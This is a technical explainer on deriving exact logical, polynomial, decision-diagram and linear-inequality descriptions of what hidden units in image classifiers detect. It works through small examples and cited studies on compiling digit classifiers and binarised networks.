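# Exact algebraic descriptions of what hidden units in image classifiers detect

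## What a hidden unit is and what an exact description of it states

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as which digit a piece of handwriting shows. Most are neural networks, which consist of many units that each do a small calculation, with settings learned from labelled examples. Some units produce the final answer, and hidden units lie between the image and that answer. Each hidden unit switches on for some images and stays off for others. An exact description of a hidden unit is a condition that holds for every image that switches it on and for no other image, whereas a loose description might be "images with curved strokes". Researchers derive exact conditions from a network's weights or from records of its activity, and write them as logical formulas, linear inequalities or polynomials.

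### Images, units and layers

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a typical grey image, each number is between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a colour image has three values at each position, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A simple network takes the grid as one long list. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, becomes a list of 784 numbers. It is often convenient to rescale the values to between 0 and 1, or to round each one to 0 (black) or 1 (white). *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses black-or-white digits of 16 by 16 pixels, so each image is a list of 256 zeros and ones.

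A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. The result is the pre-activation:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A non-linear step then turns z into the unit's output. A step unit outputs 1 when z is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs z itself when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Equivalently, a step unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches the threshold −b. Some papers, including *NullaNet* (Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram, 2018), use "bias" for the threshold itself, which has the opposite sign, so the convention is worth checking before copying numbers out of a paper.

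Suppose a step unit has two black-or-white pixels as inputs, both weights equal to 1, and a bias of −1. Its pre-activation is −1 for two black pixels, 0 for one white pixel and 1 for two, so the unit is on when at least one pixel is white. With a bias of −2, the unit is on only when both pixels are white.

Units are arranged in layers. Those in the first hidden layer take the pixels as inputs, and those in each later layer take the outputs of the layer before. The last layer is the output layer, which has one unit per label. In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units and an output layer of 10. Each unit in its first hidden layer has 784 weights, one per pixel. Each unit in its second has 64, one per first-layer unit, so none of them applies directly to a pixel.

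Many image classifiers use convolutional filters to reduce the number of weights. A filter is a small block of weights with a single bias, which the network applies at many places in the image. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes the procedure. The network places a small window over the top-left corner, multiplies each pixel under it by the matching weight, and adds up the products and the bias. It then slides the window along and repeats. The results form a new grid, the feature map. After the non-linear step, each entry of the map is a unit whose only inputs are the pixels under the window. In the network of Shi and colleagues, a 3 by 3 filter moves across the image two pixels at a time and produces a 7 by 7 map, so 49 units share the same nine weights.

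One of the smallest useful filters has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. Dive into Deep Learning applies it to a white image with a black band down the middle. The result is 0 where neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 where white changes to black and −1 where black changes to white.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't trust your eyes* that some researchers use "unit" to mean a whole channel of a convolutional layer, in effect an entire feature map, while others mean a single "neuron". An exact description needs the narrower sense, a single entry of the map, because only a single entry has one pre-activation per image and therefore one condition for being on. The description of one entry also applies to the rest of the map once the pixel coordinates shift along with the window.

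### On-sets and exactness

A description of a unit has a stated domain, which is the set of inputs to which it is meant to apply. The unit's on-set is the set of all inputs in that domain for which the unit is on. The description is exact when it is true of every input in the on-set and false of every other input in the domain.

A description can therefore fail by missing inputs for which the unit is on or by admitting inputs for which it is off. For the unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, "the left pixel is white" guarantees that the unit is on but misses the case where only the right pixel is white. "At most one pixel is white" fails in both ways, because it misses two white pixels and admits two black ones. "The left pixel or the right pixel is white" is exact. One-sided guarantees are still useful, because one can build an exact formula from the smallest of them, the prime implicants.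 A guarantee that is only probable is weaker. Shi and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast their explanations with "anchors", sets of input values that make a given label highly likely but do not ensure it.

A small change in a unit's weights can change its exact description. Dive into Deep Learning also trains a two-weight filter, from random starting values and with no bias, to reproduce the output of the edge filter above. After ten rounds of training, one version has weights of about 1.04 and −0.93, which the textbook reasonably regards as very close to 1 and −1. Suppose a ReLU follows this filter and each pixel is either black (0) or white (1). The pre-activation is 1.04 for a white pixel to the left of a black one and 0.11 for two white pixels, so the unit is on in both cases. It is 0 for two black pixels and −0.93 for a black pixel to the left of a white one, so the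 unit is off in both cases. The exact description is therefore "the left pixel is white". A glance at the weights could suggest "white-to-black edge", but that description is wrong for one of the four possible inputs, two white pixels.

The usual ways of showing what a unit detects produce examples rather than a rule. One is to run a large collection of images through the network and display those, often nine, that excite the unit most. Another is feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, usually with a penalty to keep the picture natural-looking. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, observe that a collection may lack informative images, and that a picture of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the bird or the branch matters. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*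 (2016), by the same researchers, describes a problem with synthesised images. The output unit for "grocery store" responds to both rows of produce and shopfronts, and a single synthesised image tends to muddle the two. Geirhos and colleagues proved a more general limit. Suppose one knows the images that excite a unit most and least, and its activation on both. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the activation on other images from these facts can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint of the two activations. This is a result about guarantees, and the paper still recommends such pictures for exploration. The two small units above show the same problem. Two white pixels give each unit its highest pre-activation and two black pixels its lowest, yet the unit with bias −1 requires only one white pixel and the unit with bias −2 requires both.

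### Three choices before any derivation

Deriving an exact description of a hidden unit requires deciding when the unit counts as on, which variables the description may use, and which domain it covers. Different decisions give different exact descriptions of the same unit.

A step unit's output is either on or off, but a ReLU unit's output is graded, so reducing it to on or off loses information. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) gives the example of a ReLU unit with no bias and two unequal positive weights. The unit outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, the smaller weight when only one input is 1, and the larger weight when only the other is 1. Two truth values cannot distinguish these three outputs. By convention, a ReLU unit is on whenever its output is above zero, but a higher cut-off is just as legitimate if one states it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the trained filter above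 no longer counts as on for two white pixels, and "white-to-black edge" becomes an exact description.

Whether a pre-activation of exactly 0 counts as on can change what a unit detects. The unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 has a pre-activation of 0 when only one pixel is white, which turns a step unit on but leaves a ReLU unit off. With the same weights and bias, a step unit therefore detects that at least one pixel is white, while a ReLU unit detects that both are. Yerrapati and colleagues count exactly 0 as on throughout, although the hidden layers of their MNIST classifier use ReLU. Pre-activations of exactly 0 should hardly ever occur on grey images, but they are common with black-or-white pixels and whole-number weights.

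Choosing the variables is harder. A description may refer to pixels, to earlier units, or to named visual features such as "stripe" or "wheel". Logic circuit designers face a similar choice. *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization* (2007) distinguishes a component's local function, which gives its behaviour in terms of its immediate inputs, from its global function, which gives its behaviour in terms of the inputs to the whole network. For a hidden unit deep in a classifier, the local function comes directly from one set of weights, but it is informative only to someone who already knows what the earlier units detect. The global function refers only to pixels, and it can be enormous. Named features could give a description that people can follow, but they add a source of error, because someone must first decide whether each image contains a stripe.

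An exact description also has a domain, the set of images over which it holds. For black-or-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, the widest domain contains 2²⁵⁶ images, a number with 78 digits, and almost all of them would look like static. A description that is exact over this domain has no exceptions, even on images constructed to mislead the network. A description can instead cover only the inputs that occur in some dataset. Nazemi and colleagues did this to turn units into compact logic circuits. They recorded each unit's output only for the input combinations that arose from training images, and put all other combinations in a "don't-care" set, for which the circuit may give either answer. The recorded combinations, divided by output into an on-set and an off-set, grow in proportion to the number of training images, whereas a complete table doubles in length with every additional input.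 The resulting formula is exact on the training images but is not guaranteed to match the unit on new ones.

### A unit that detects a difference between two pixels

One minimal edge detector is a unit that depends on two neighbouring black-or-white pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, and is on exactly when they differ. It responds equally to black-to-white and white-to-black changes, unlike the filter with weights 1 and −1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or" (XOR).

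No single step unit can compute XOR from the two pixels. *The XOR Problem*, a textbook chapter, describes XOR as the simplest Boolean function (a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every combination of 0/1 inputs) that a single-layer network cannot compute. To compute XOR, the unit must be off for two black pixels, so b < 0. It must be on for one white pixel on either side, so w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0. But w₁ + w₂ + b is the pre-activation for two white pixels, so the unit is on for them, while XOR requires it to be off.

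One layer of earlier units removes the obstacle. Yerrapati and colleagues use the two units already described: h₁, which is on when at least one pixel is white, and h₂, which is on when both are. A later step unit can take h₁ with weight 1, h₂ with weight −1, and a bias of −1. Its pre-activation reaches zero only when h₁ is on and h₂ is off.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ (at least one white) | h₂ (both white) | Pre-activation h₁ − h₂ − 1 | Edge unit |
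|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | off |

Over the domain of all four inputs, the on-set is the two middle rows. Neither pixel alone predicts the unit. For each value of x₁, the unit is on in one row and off in the other, and the same is true of the right pixel. Averaging doesn't help either, because the mean of the two inputs that switch the unit on is a pair of mid-grey pixels, and so is the mean of the two that leave it off. Any method that scores pixels one at a time and adds up the scores will find nothing, even though the two pixels together determine the unit.

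The choice of variables changes the wording of the description but not the on-set. The edge unit is on when exactly one of the pixels x₁ and x₂ is white. In terms of earlier units, it is on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off, and in terms of named features, it is on when there is a vertical edge between the two positions. The choice of domain can change which descriptions are exact. If a dataset never contained two white pixels at these positions, the last row of the table would drop out, and "at least one pixel is white" would describe the unit exactly on that dataset, though it would be wrong for any image with two white pixels there.

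The unit also has a ReLU counterpart for grey pixels, which adds the outputs of two ReLU units with pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. It is on whenever the two pixel values differ. Inequalities suit such units because a ReLU network divides the space of images into linear regions, and within each region every pre-activation is a linear function of the pixels. Polynomials can express the condition for one unit, and collections of polynomials called neural ideals describe which on/off patterns occur across many units together.

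| Form of description | The two-pixel unit in this form | Kind of unit it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | (x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁) | Step units with inputs of 0 or 1 |
| Linear inequalities | x₁ − x₂ > 0 or x₂ − x₁ > 0 | ReLU units on grey or colour images |
| Polynomials | x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₁) = 1 | Units of either kind, singly or in groups, once their states are 0s and 1s |

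## Finding the pixel combinations when inputs are black or white

A step unit is either on or off, so when its inputs are all 0 or 1, it computes a Boolean function. Anyone who has the weights can write out that function by calculating the pre-activation for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have only eight combinations, but the 256 pixels of a small black-or-white digit have 2²⁵⁶, so a practical method has to find the function without checking every combination.

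### A unit with three inputs

Shi and colleagues give a small example. The unit has inputs A, B and C, which one can picture as three pixels, each white (1) or black (0). The weights are 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and the bias is −0.52, so the unit is on when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Pre-activation | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.52 | off |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | −1.57 | off |
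| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.43 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.62 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.63 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.42 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1.58 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.53 | on |

If C is black, the unit is on when at least one of A and B is white. If C is white, the unit is on only when both A and B are white.

Different weights and thresholds can give the same table. The smallest weighted sum in any "on" row is 0.95 and the largest in any "off" row is 0.10, so any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 gives the same result. The weights 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 also give this table, and they make the function easier to see. The condition A + B − C ≥ 1 is the same as A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 2, so the unit is on when at least two of these hold: A is white, B is white, C is black.

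Infinitely many weight settings therefore produce only a limited number of functions. Three inputs allow 256 Boolean functions, and a step unit can compute 104 of them. For n inputs, the number of these "threshold functions" is at most about 2 to the power n², far below the total of 2 to the power 2ⁿ Boolean functions. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) notes that nobody knows the exact number of threshold functions.

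### Prime implicants

A set of fixed input values is an implicant of the unit if it guarantees that the unit is on, whatever the other inputs are. "A white, B white, C black" is an implicant, but a wasteful one, since the guarantee survives without C. "A white, B white" is a prime implicant, because dropping either pixel destroys the guarantee. The unit has three prime implicants:

- A and B
- A and not C
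- B and not C

Joined by "or", they form an exact description.

For a single step unit, it is easy to check whether fixing certain pixels guarantees that the unit turns on, even with hundreds of pixels. We give every remaining pixel the value that makes the sum smallest, black where its weight is positive and white where it is negative, and check whether the sum still reaches the threshold. If A is white and C is black, the sum is lowest when B is black, and at 1.15 it still reaches the threshold. If only A is fixed at white, the sum is lowest when B is black and C is white, and at 0.10 it is too low.

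The same reasoning explains why A and B appear in the list only as white and C only as black. Changing a pixel with a positive weight from black to white can never switch a step unit off. Deeper units don't always have this property. For example, the two-pixel edge detector from the previous section is on when one pixel is white and off when both are.

We can also describe the unit by its necessary conditions, called prime implicates. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) defines a prime implicate as a strongest "or" statement that follows from the formula. For this unit the prime implicates are "A or B", "A or not C" and "B or not C", and the unit is on exactly when all three are true. Each is necessary for the unit to be on, whereas a prime implicant is sufficient.

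### The same function as a polynomial

A polynomial can replace the logical formula. For each "on" row, one writes a product that equals 1 on that row and 0 on every other. The row where only B is white gives (1 − A)B(1 − C), for instance. Adding the products for all four rows and multiplying out gives

A + B − AB − AC − BC + 2ABC

This polynomial equals 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. It is useful mainly because it also works with probabilities. If the three pixels are white independently of one another, substituting their probabilities for A, B and C gives the probability that the unit is on. Setting each to one half gives one half, which matches the four "on" rows out of eight. The polynomial also shows when a pixel matters. The terms that contain A add up to A(1 − B − C + 2BC), and the bracket is 1 when B and C are equal and 0 when they differ, so changing A changes the unit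 only when B and C have the same colour.

In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the last term vanishes and minus signs become plus signs:

A + B + AB + AC + BC (mod 2)

This form contains the term ABC exactly when the number of "on" rows is odd, so its absence here means that the number is even. Functions built from "exclusive or" are also very short in this form. The two-pixel edge detector is x₁ + x₂ modulo 2, compared with x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ in ordinary arithmetic. Each form is unique once multiplied out, so two units with different weights compute the same function exactly when their polynomials match. Neither form directly shows which pixel combinations guarantee that the unit is on. For example, both polynomials include A as a separate term, but a white A does not guarantee that the unit is on.

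A sign representation is a looser kind of polynomial that only has to have the right sign. The pre-activation is one, and so is A + B − C − 1, with zero counting as on. According to *Representing Boolean Functions Using Polynomials* (Zou, 2013), in practice people usually prefer sign representations to exact ones, because each function has many and they can look for one with few terms. The product terms in the exact polynomial are also used in neural ideals, which describe the input patterns that never occur.

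### How to find prime implicants, and why the list explodes

The standard procedure is the Quine–McCluskey method, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine and the engineer Edward McCluskey. It starts from the "on" rows, here 010, 100, 110 and 111 in the order A, B, C. It then merges any two rows that differ in one position and puts a dash there, because the value in that position makes no difference:

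- 010 and 110 merge into –10, "B and not C".
- 100 and 110 merge into 1–0, "A and not C".
- 110 and 111 merge into 11–, "A and B".

The method keeps merging the results as long as two of them have dashes in the same places and differ in exactly one other position. No two do here, so it stops. Any term that has not merged into a shorter one is a prime implicant.

A final stage looks for the smallest set of prime implicants that covers every "on" row. For a step unit, this stage removes none of them, because each prime implicant is the only one that covers the row in which the pixels it leaves out take the values least favorable to turning the unit on. In the example, only "B and not C" covers 010, only "A and not C" covers 100, and only "A and B" covers 111.

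That fact makes lists of pixel combinations impractical for ordinary units. Consider a 5 by 5 patch of pixels, all with weight 1, and a threshold of 13. Any 13 white pixels switch the unit on, but 12 are not enough, so its prime implicants are the 5,200,300 ways of choosing 13 pixels out of 25. An image with exactly 13 white pixels satisfies only one of them, so none is redundant, and no other list of "and" combinations joined by "or" can be shorter. The description "at least 13 of the 25 pixels are white" is also exact and fits on one line.

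The length of the list depends heavily on the threshold. The same 25 pixels have 25 prime implicants with a threshold of 1, 2,300 with a threshold of 3, and only one with a threshold of 25. The list is longest when the threshold is near the middle. With a threshold of 13, Quine–McCluskey merging would struggle even before producing the list, because it would have to start from 16,777,216 "on" rows.

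Counting gives a short description only because the weights are equal. With 25 different weights, the shortest exact description may be the original inequality, but some simple questions are hard to answer from it, such as how many images switch the unit on. A decision diagram makes such questions easy to answer. It is longer than the inequality but usually far shorter than the list.

### Decision diagrams from partial sums

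A decision diagram is a graph of pixel tests. One starts at the top, looks at the pixel named there, and follows the branch for its value to the next test until reaching "on" or "off". A plain tree of tests for n pixels needs 2ⁿ − 1 nodes. A diagram is smaller because branches share a node when the remaining pixels determine the result in the same way.

For a step unit, the partial sum decides which branches can share. Once some pixels have known values, they affect the outcome only through their total contribution. Take the three-input unit with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1, and test A, then B, then C:

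| Node | Partial sum on arrival | If the pixel is black | If the pixel is white |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | go to B₀ | go to B₁ |
| B₀ | 0 | off | go to C |
| B₁ | 1 | go to C | on |
| C | 1 | on | off |

If one of A and B is white and the other is black, the partial sum is 1, so both of these routes lead to the same node C. The other two routes end before C. If A and B are both black, the sum is 0 and C cannot raise it, so the unit is off. If both are white, the sum is 2 and C can lower it only to 1, so the unit is on. The diagram therefore has four nodes, while the full tree has seven.

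Different partial sums can also share a node. With the original weights, the two routes to C give sums of 1.15 and 0.95. A white C subtracts 1.05, and the final sum must be at least 0.52, so any partial sum from 0.52 up to but not including 1.57 meets the threshold only if C is black. Darwiche describes the same idea for another type of classifier, under the name "equivalence intervals".

With a finished diagram, one can count the "on" inputs quickly by working up from the bottom. Node C is on for half of its inputs. Node B₀ leads to "off" or to C, so it is on for a quarter. Node B₁ leads to C or to "on", so it is on for three quarters. The average of these two fractions is one half, so node A is on for four of the eight inputs. The work grows with the number of nodes rather than the number of possible images.

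Shi and colleagues prove a bound on the size of such diagrams when the weights and threshold are whole numbers. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. Each of the n levels has at most about 2W partial sums that need distinguishing, so the diagram has O(nW) nodes, meaning at most a constant multiple of nW. Filling in a table with one cell for each level and partial sum builds the diagram in O(nW) time. For the 25-pixel unit, W is 13 + 25 = 38 and nW is 950. The actual diagram, which replaces a list of 5,200,300 prime implicants, needs only 169 nodes, because each node records how many white and how many black pixels have come up so far, and 13 pixels of either color determine the unit's output.

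For weights that are not whole numbers, the general bound is O(2^(n/2)) nodes. Through the first half of the pixels, there are at most 2^(n/2) different routes through the diagram. After that, the remaining pixels can add at most 2^(n/2) different amounts, so the possible partial sums fall into at most 2^(n/2) + 1 groups with different outcomes. The bound grows as the square root of the table's size, which makes it much smaller than the table for 25 pixels, but for 256 pixels it is still 2¹²⁸, a number with 39 digits.

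A much better general bound is unlikely, because compiling a unit with arbitrary weights into such a diagram is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many problems that have no known fast method, such as deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly K. To turn that problem into a unit, each number becomes the weight of a pixel, one extra pixel gets weight 1, and the threshold is K + 1. The extra pixel can change the unit's state only if the weights of the other white pixels add up to exactly K, so checking the finished diagram for whether the extra pixel ever matters would answer the question. The O(nW) bound is consistent with this, since weights with 50 digits take little space to write down but make W enormous.

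Trained weights have many digits, so the usual approach is to keep only a few. Shi and colleagues tested this on a single unit that took all 256 pixels of a digit image and separated zeros from ones. Averaged over ten training runs, its accuracy on test images was 98.6% with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. This unit was a complete classifier, but first-layer hidden units in a fully connected network have the same form, so the result applies to them directly.

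The resulting diagram is exact for the rounded unit, which may differ from the trained one. Multiplying the three-input unit's weights and bias by ten and then dropping the decimals gives 11A + 9B − 10C − 5 ≥ 0, which has the same truth table as the original. Dropping the decimals without multiplying first gives A − C ≥ 0. This unit is on when all three pixels are black and when A and C are white and B is black, but the original is off in both cases. Accuracy on test images does not show whether rounding has changed the unit's behavior, because the test images may not include the affected inputs.

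### Units in deeper layers

When the first layer consists of step units, a unit in the second layer also has inputs of 0 or 1, so everything above applies to it. This gives a formula in terms of earlier units, and replacing each earlier unit with its own formula gives one in terms of pixels. For the two-pixel edge detector, "h₁ and not h₂" becomes "(x₁ or x₂) and not (x₁ and x₂)".

Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, work through a larger case with three inputs, three hidden units and one output unit. Their network is binarised, which means that all weights are −1 or 1. Inputs and hidden units also take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. In such a network every unit comes down to counting. Suppose that m of a unit's n inputs match the sign of their weights. The matching inputs contribute m and the others −(n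 − m), so the unit is on when 2m − n + b ≥ 0, or equivalently when m is at least (n − b)/2. The hidden unit h₁ has weights −1, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0.16, so it needs at least 1.42 matches, which means two. The full network is:

- h₁ is on when at least two of "not x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" hold.
- h₂ is on when at least two of "not x₁", "not x₂" and "not x₃" hold.
- h₃ is on when at least two of "x₁", "x₂" and "x₃" hold.
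- The output is on when at least two of "h₁", "h₂" and "not h₃" hold.

Direct substitution gives an output formula several lines long, which simplifies to "no two of the three inputs are on". It simplifies this far because h₂ is on exactly when h₃ is off, so "h₂" and "not h₃" always agree and together override h₁. The output therefore always equals h₂, and the hidden unit h₁ has no effect on it, even though h₁ has an exact description.

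In larger networks the formulas can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so Bertossi and León simplify after every step. They tested the method on a network with 13 inputs, 13 hidden units and one output unit, using housing data rather than images. Substitution and simplification took 1.3 hours and gave a formula with 2,391 clauses. Converting that formula into a circuit of 18,671 nodes took less than a second.

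The conversion is worthwhile because a correct formula can still be awkward to use. The three prime implicants of the A, B, C unit are each true of two inputs out of eight. Adding these counts gives six "on" inputs, but there are only four, because the input with A and B white and C black satisfies all three implicants and is counted three times. An equivalent formula is "C and A and B, or not C and A, or not C and not A and B". Its three parts never overlap, so their counts of 1, 2 and 1 add up to the correct total. In general, counting is fast for circuits in which the alternatives joined by "or" never overlap and the parts joined by "and" share no variables. Researchers call such circuits tractable, and call the process of producing them knowledge compilation.

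Shi and colleagues compile the network into one such form, the sentential decision diagram (SDD), which can branch on whole sub-formulas rather than only on single variables, as an ordinary decision diagram does. They first turn every unit into a small circuit and connect the circuits as in the network. Then they work from the pixels towards the output, building an SDD for each gate from the SDDs of its inputs. Combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so a long series of combinations can still become unmanageable. If it doesn't, the procedure produces an exact pixel-level description of every hidden unit before it reaches the output.

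### A digit classifier compiled in full

Shi and colleagues applied this procedure to convolutional networks that distinguish two handwritten digits from the standard USPS collection. The 3 by 3 filter described earlier produces the first map of hidden units. A 2 by 2 filter, which also moves two steps at a time, turns that into a 3 by 3 map, and a single output unit takes those nine values. Each unit in the second map depends on a 5 by 5 patch of pixels. No unit has more than nine direct inputs, so its local truth table has at most 512 rows. The units used a smooth version of the step function during training, and the researchers replaced it with a true step afterwards.

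A network that separates zeros from ones reached 98.74% accuracy, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The SDD reproduces the network's output for all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. It describes the output unit, as do the other results the researchers report for these networks.

The researchers used the circuit to find the smallest sets of pixel values that guarantee the network's answer for individual images. For one image of a zero, three white pixels guarantee the answer "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels are. An eighth of all possible images have those three pixels white, so the network classifies all of them as zeros. For one image of a one, the set consisted of two white pixels in the centre and three black patches to the left and right. The researchers then kept the three white pixels from the zero and filled in the rest so that the picture looked like a one. The network still classified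 it as a zero, as guaranteed. They also made an image that looked like a zero but that the network classified as a one, and found similar results with other pairs of digits.

They conclude that the network has not learned the conceptual difference between the digits and relies on pixels that happen to separate the training images well. The fooling images support this conclusion because a person would read them correctly, but these images come from a much wider domain than the handwriting the network was trained on.

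The circuit also shows which pixels can affect the output. Most pixels push the output in only one direction. Many along the right and bottom edges have no effect because the filters never reach them. A block nearer the middle is covered by a filter but also has no effect, because its pixels feed only one filter in the second layer and the output doesn't depend on that filter's result. This is one of the study's few findings about the role of a hidden unit, and it doesn't describe what the unit detects.

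The researchers trained the same design to distinguish ones from twos from two random starting points. The networks reached 98.18% and 96.93% accuracy, but their SDDs had 1,298 and 203 nodes. Across all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, an average of 11.77 pixels had to change to alter the more accurate network's answer, compared with 3.62 for the other. Computing these averages is possible only because the circuit allows fast counting. On test images, the averages were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

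The order in which a unit's diagram tests its pixels can change the size of these circuits, and n pixels have n! orders. *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) presents a method that avoids searching through them. It repeatedly picks the pixel that best separates "on" inputs from "off" inputs, then merges nodes with similar proportions of each. It starts from all 2ⁿ inputs, which is feasible for nine pixels but impossible for 256. On ten networks of nearly the same design as Shi and colleagues', it produced circuits of 1,595 to 4,963 gates. The general method's circuits had 3,994 to 6,049 gates, even with the best of 100 random orders. Replacing the smooth function with true steps, which makes the units Boolean, lowered accuracy in this study from 99.73% to 99.22%.

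### Binarised networks

Single units are easy to compile when their weights are all −1 or 1. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that every hidden unit in a binarised network then has the form "at least k of these n conditions hold", where each condition is an input or its negation. Such networks usually rescale each weighted sum before the step, which only changes k or reverses the conditions. The diagram for one unit has O((n − k)k) nodes. For a first-layer unit with 784 pixels, the worst case is about 154,000 nodes, and the diagram is exact over all 2⁷⁸⁴ images. This result describes a hidden unit directly, although a person may not learn much from "at least 392 of these 784 pixel conditions hold".

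Combining the units is much harder. Zhang and colleagues trained twelve binarised networks on MNIST digits, most of them on images shrunk to fewer pixels. They tried to compile each of the five smallest networks for every possible input, with a limit of eight hours per network.

| Layer sizes, from pixels to labels | Test accuracy | Diagram nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 20, 10 | 12.23% | 288 | almost none |
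| 16, 32, 10 | 28.63% | 18,864 | 0.78 seconds |
| 16, 64, 32, 10 | 25.14% | 17,636 | 28 seconds |
| 36, 15, 10, 10 | 27.12% | 152,830,875 | about 3 hours |
| 64, 10, 10 | 49.16% | not finished | over 8 hours |

Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the networks that they could compile completely were poor classifiers. Shi and colleagues' networks were far more accurate and took more pixels as input, but they distinguished only two digits, and their small filters limited how many pixels each hidden unit depended on.

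For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues considered only images that differ from a given image in at most a few pixels. For a network with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers and 88.23% accuracy, computing the description took 238 seconds on average when up to six pixels could differ. The description is exact for all of the roughly 320 trillion images within that distance, but does not cover any others. The researchers also reduced the computation by considering, for each layer, only the input patterns that the previous layer can produce.

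They extracted prime implicants from these diagrams too, along with "essential features", the pixel values shared by every image in the region that receives a given label. Both concern the output labels. In their example of prime implicants, only the 28 pixels in the top row of an image of the digit 1 could vary, so each implicant guarantees the label only if the other 756 pixels stay as they are.

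Later work keeps the counting conditions but often doesn't produce a complete pixel-level description. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) represents each unit by a Boolean variable that is true exactly when enough of the unit's inputs match, and passes these constraints to automated reasoning software. The set of constraints is about as large as the network, and each constraint describes a unit exactly in terms of its direct inputs. The heavy computation happens later, when the software has to answer a question about the whole network.

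*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) shows that even the simplest question can require a lot of computation. Deciding whether any input switches on the output of a binarised network is NP-complete. The proof builds logical formulas out of units. With inputs of −1 and 1, a unit that adds three inputs and a constant 2 is on unless all three inputs are −1, so it computes "or". A unit that adds m inputs and subtracts m − 1 is on only when all of them are 1, so it computes "and". A layer of "or" units that feeds one "and" unit can therefore represent any formula in the standard form of the satisfiability problem, the best-known NP-complete problem.

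Goyal and Dutta state the result for a network's output, but the "and" unit could also be a hidden unit in the second layer of a deeper network. For a single binarised unit connected to the pixels, it is easy to find an image that switches it on by matching every pixel to the sign of its weight. For a unit in the second layer, no known method can always decide quickly whether such an image exists, so none can always quickly produce a tractable pixel-level description either.

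## Describing ReLU units on grey and colour images by linear inequalities

Lists of pixel combinations suit black-or-white images, but a grey pixel usually has 256 possible values. Suppose a first-layer ReLU unit has two neighbouring grey pixels as inputs, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If its weights are 1 and −1 and its bias is −0.5, it is on when the left pixel is brighter than the right by more than half the full range, or at least 128 levels on the original scale.

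The inequality x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 describes this unit exactly, both for discrete grey levels and for brightness that can take any value between 0 and 1. With 256 grey levels, 8,256 of the 65,536 combinations of two grey values switch the unit on. These combinations can be grouped into ranges, such as "left at least 128 and right 0" or "left at least 129 and right at most 1", but an exact list still needs 128 such terms because each borderline pair, such as 129 and 1, needs its own. The number of terms grows in proportion to the number of grey levels, and no finite list is exact if brightness is continuous.

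### Half-spaces and pieces

Every first-layer ReLU unit is active exactly when its inputs satisfy an inequality of the form w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0. The images that satisfy it make up a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line for two pixels, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more. Colour only adds inputs, because each pixel has three values instead of one, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs.

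A unit in the second hidden layer takes the outputs of first-layer ReLU units, and each of those outputs is either zero or a linear function of the pixels. Once we know which first-layer units are on, we can replace every "off" output with zero and every "on" output with its pre-activation. The second-layer unit's pre-activation is then a weighted sum of linear functions, so it is linear too. The same reasoning applies to later layers. All images with the same on/off pattern therefore share one linear formula for each unit.

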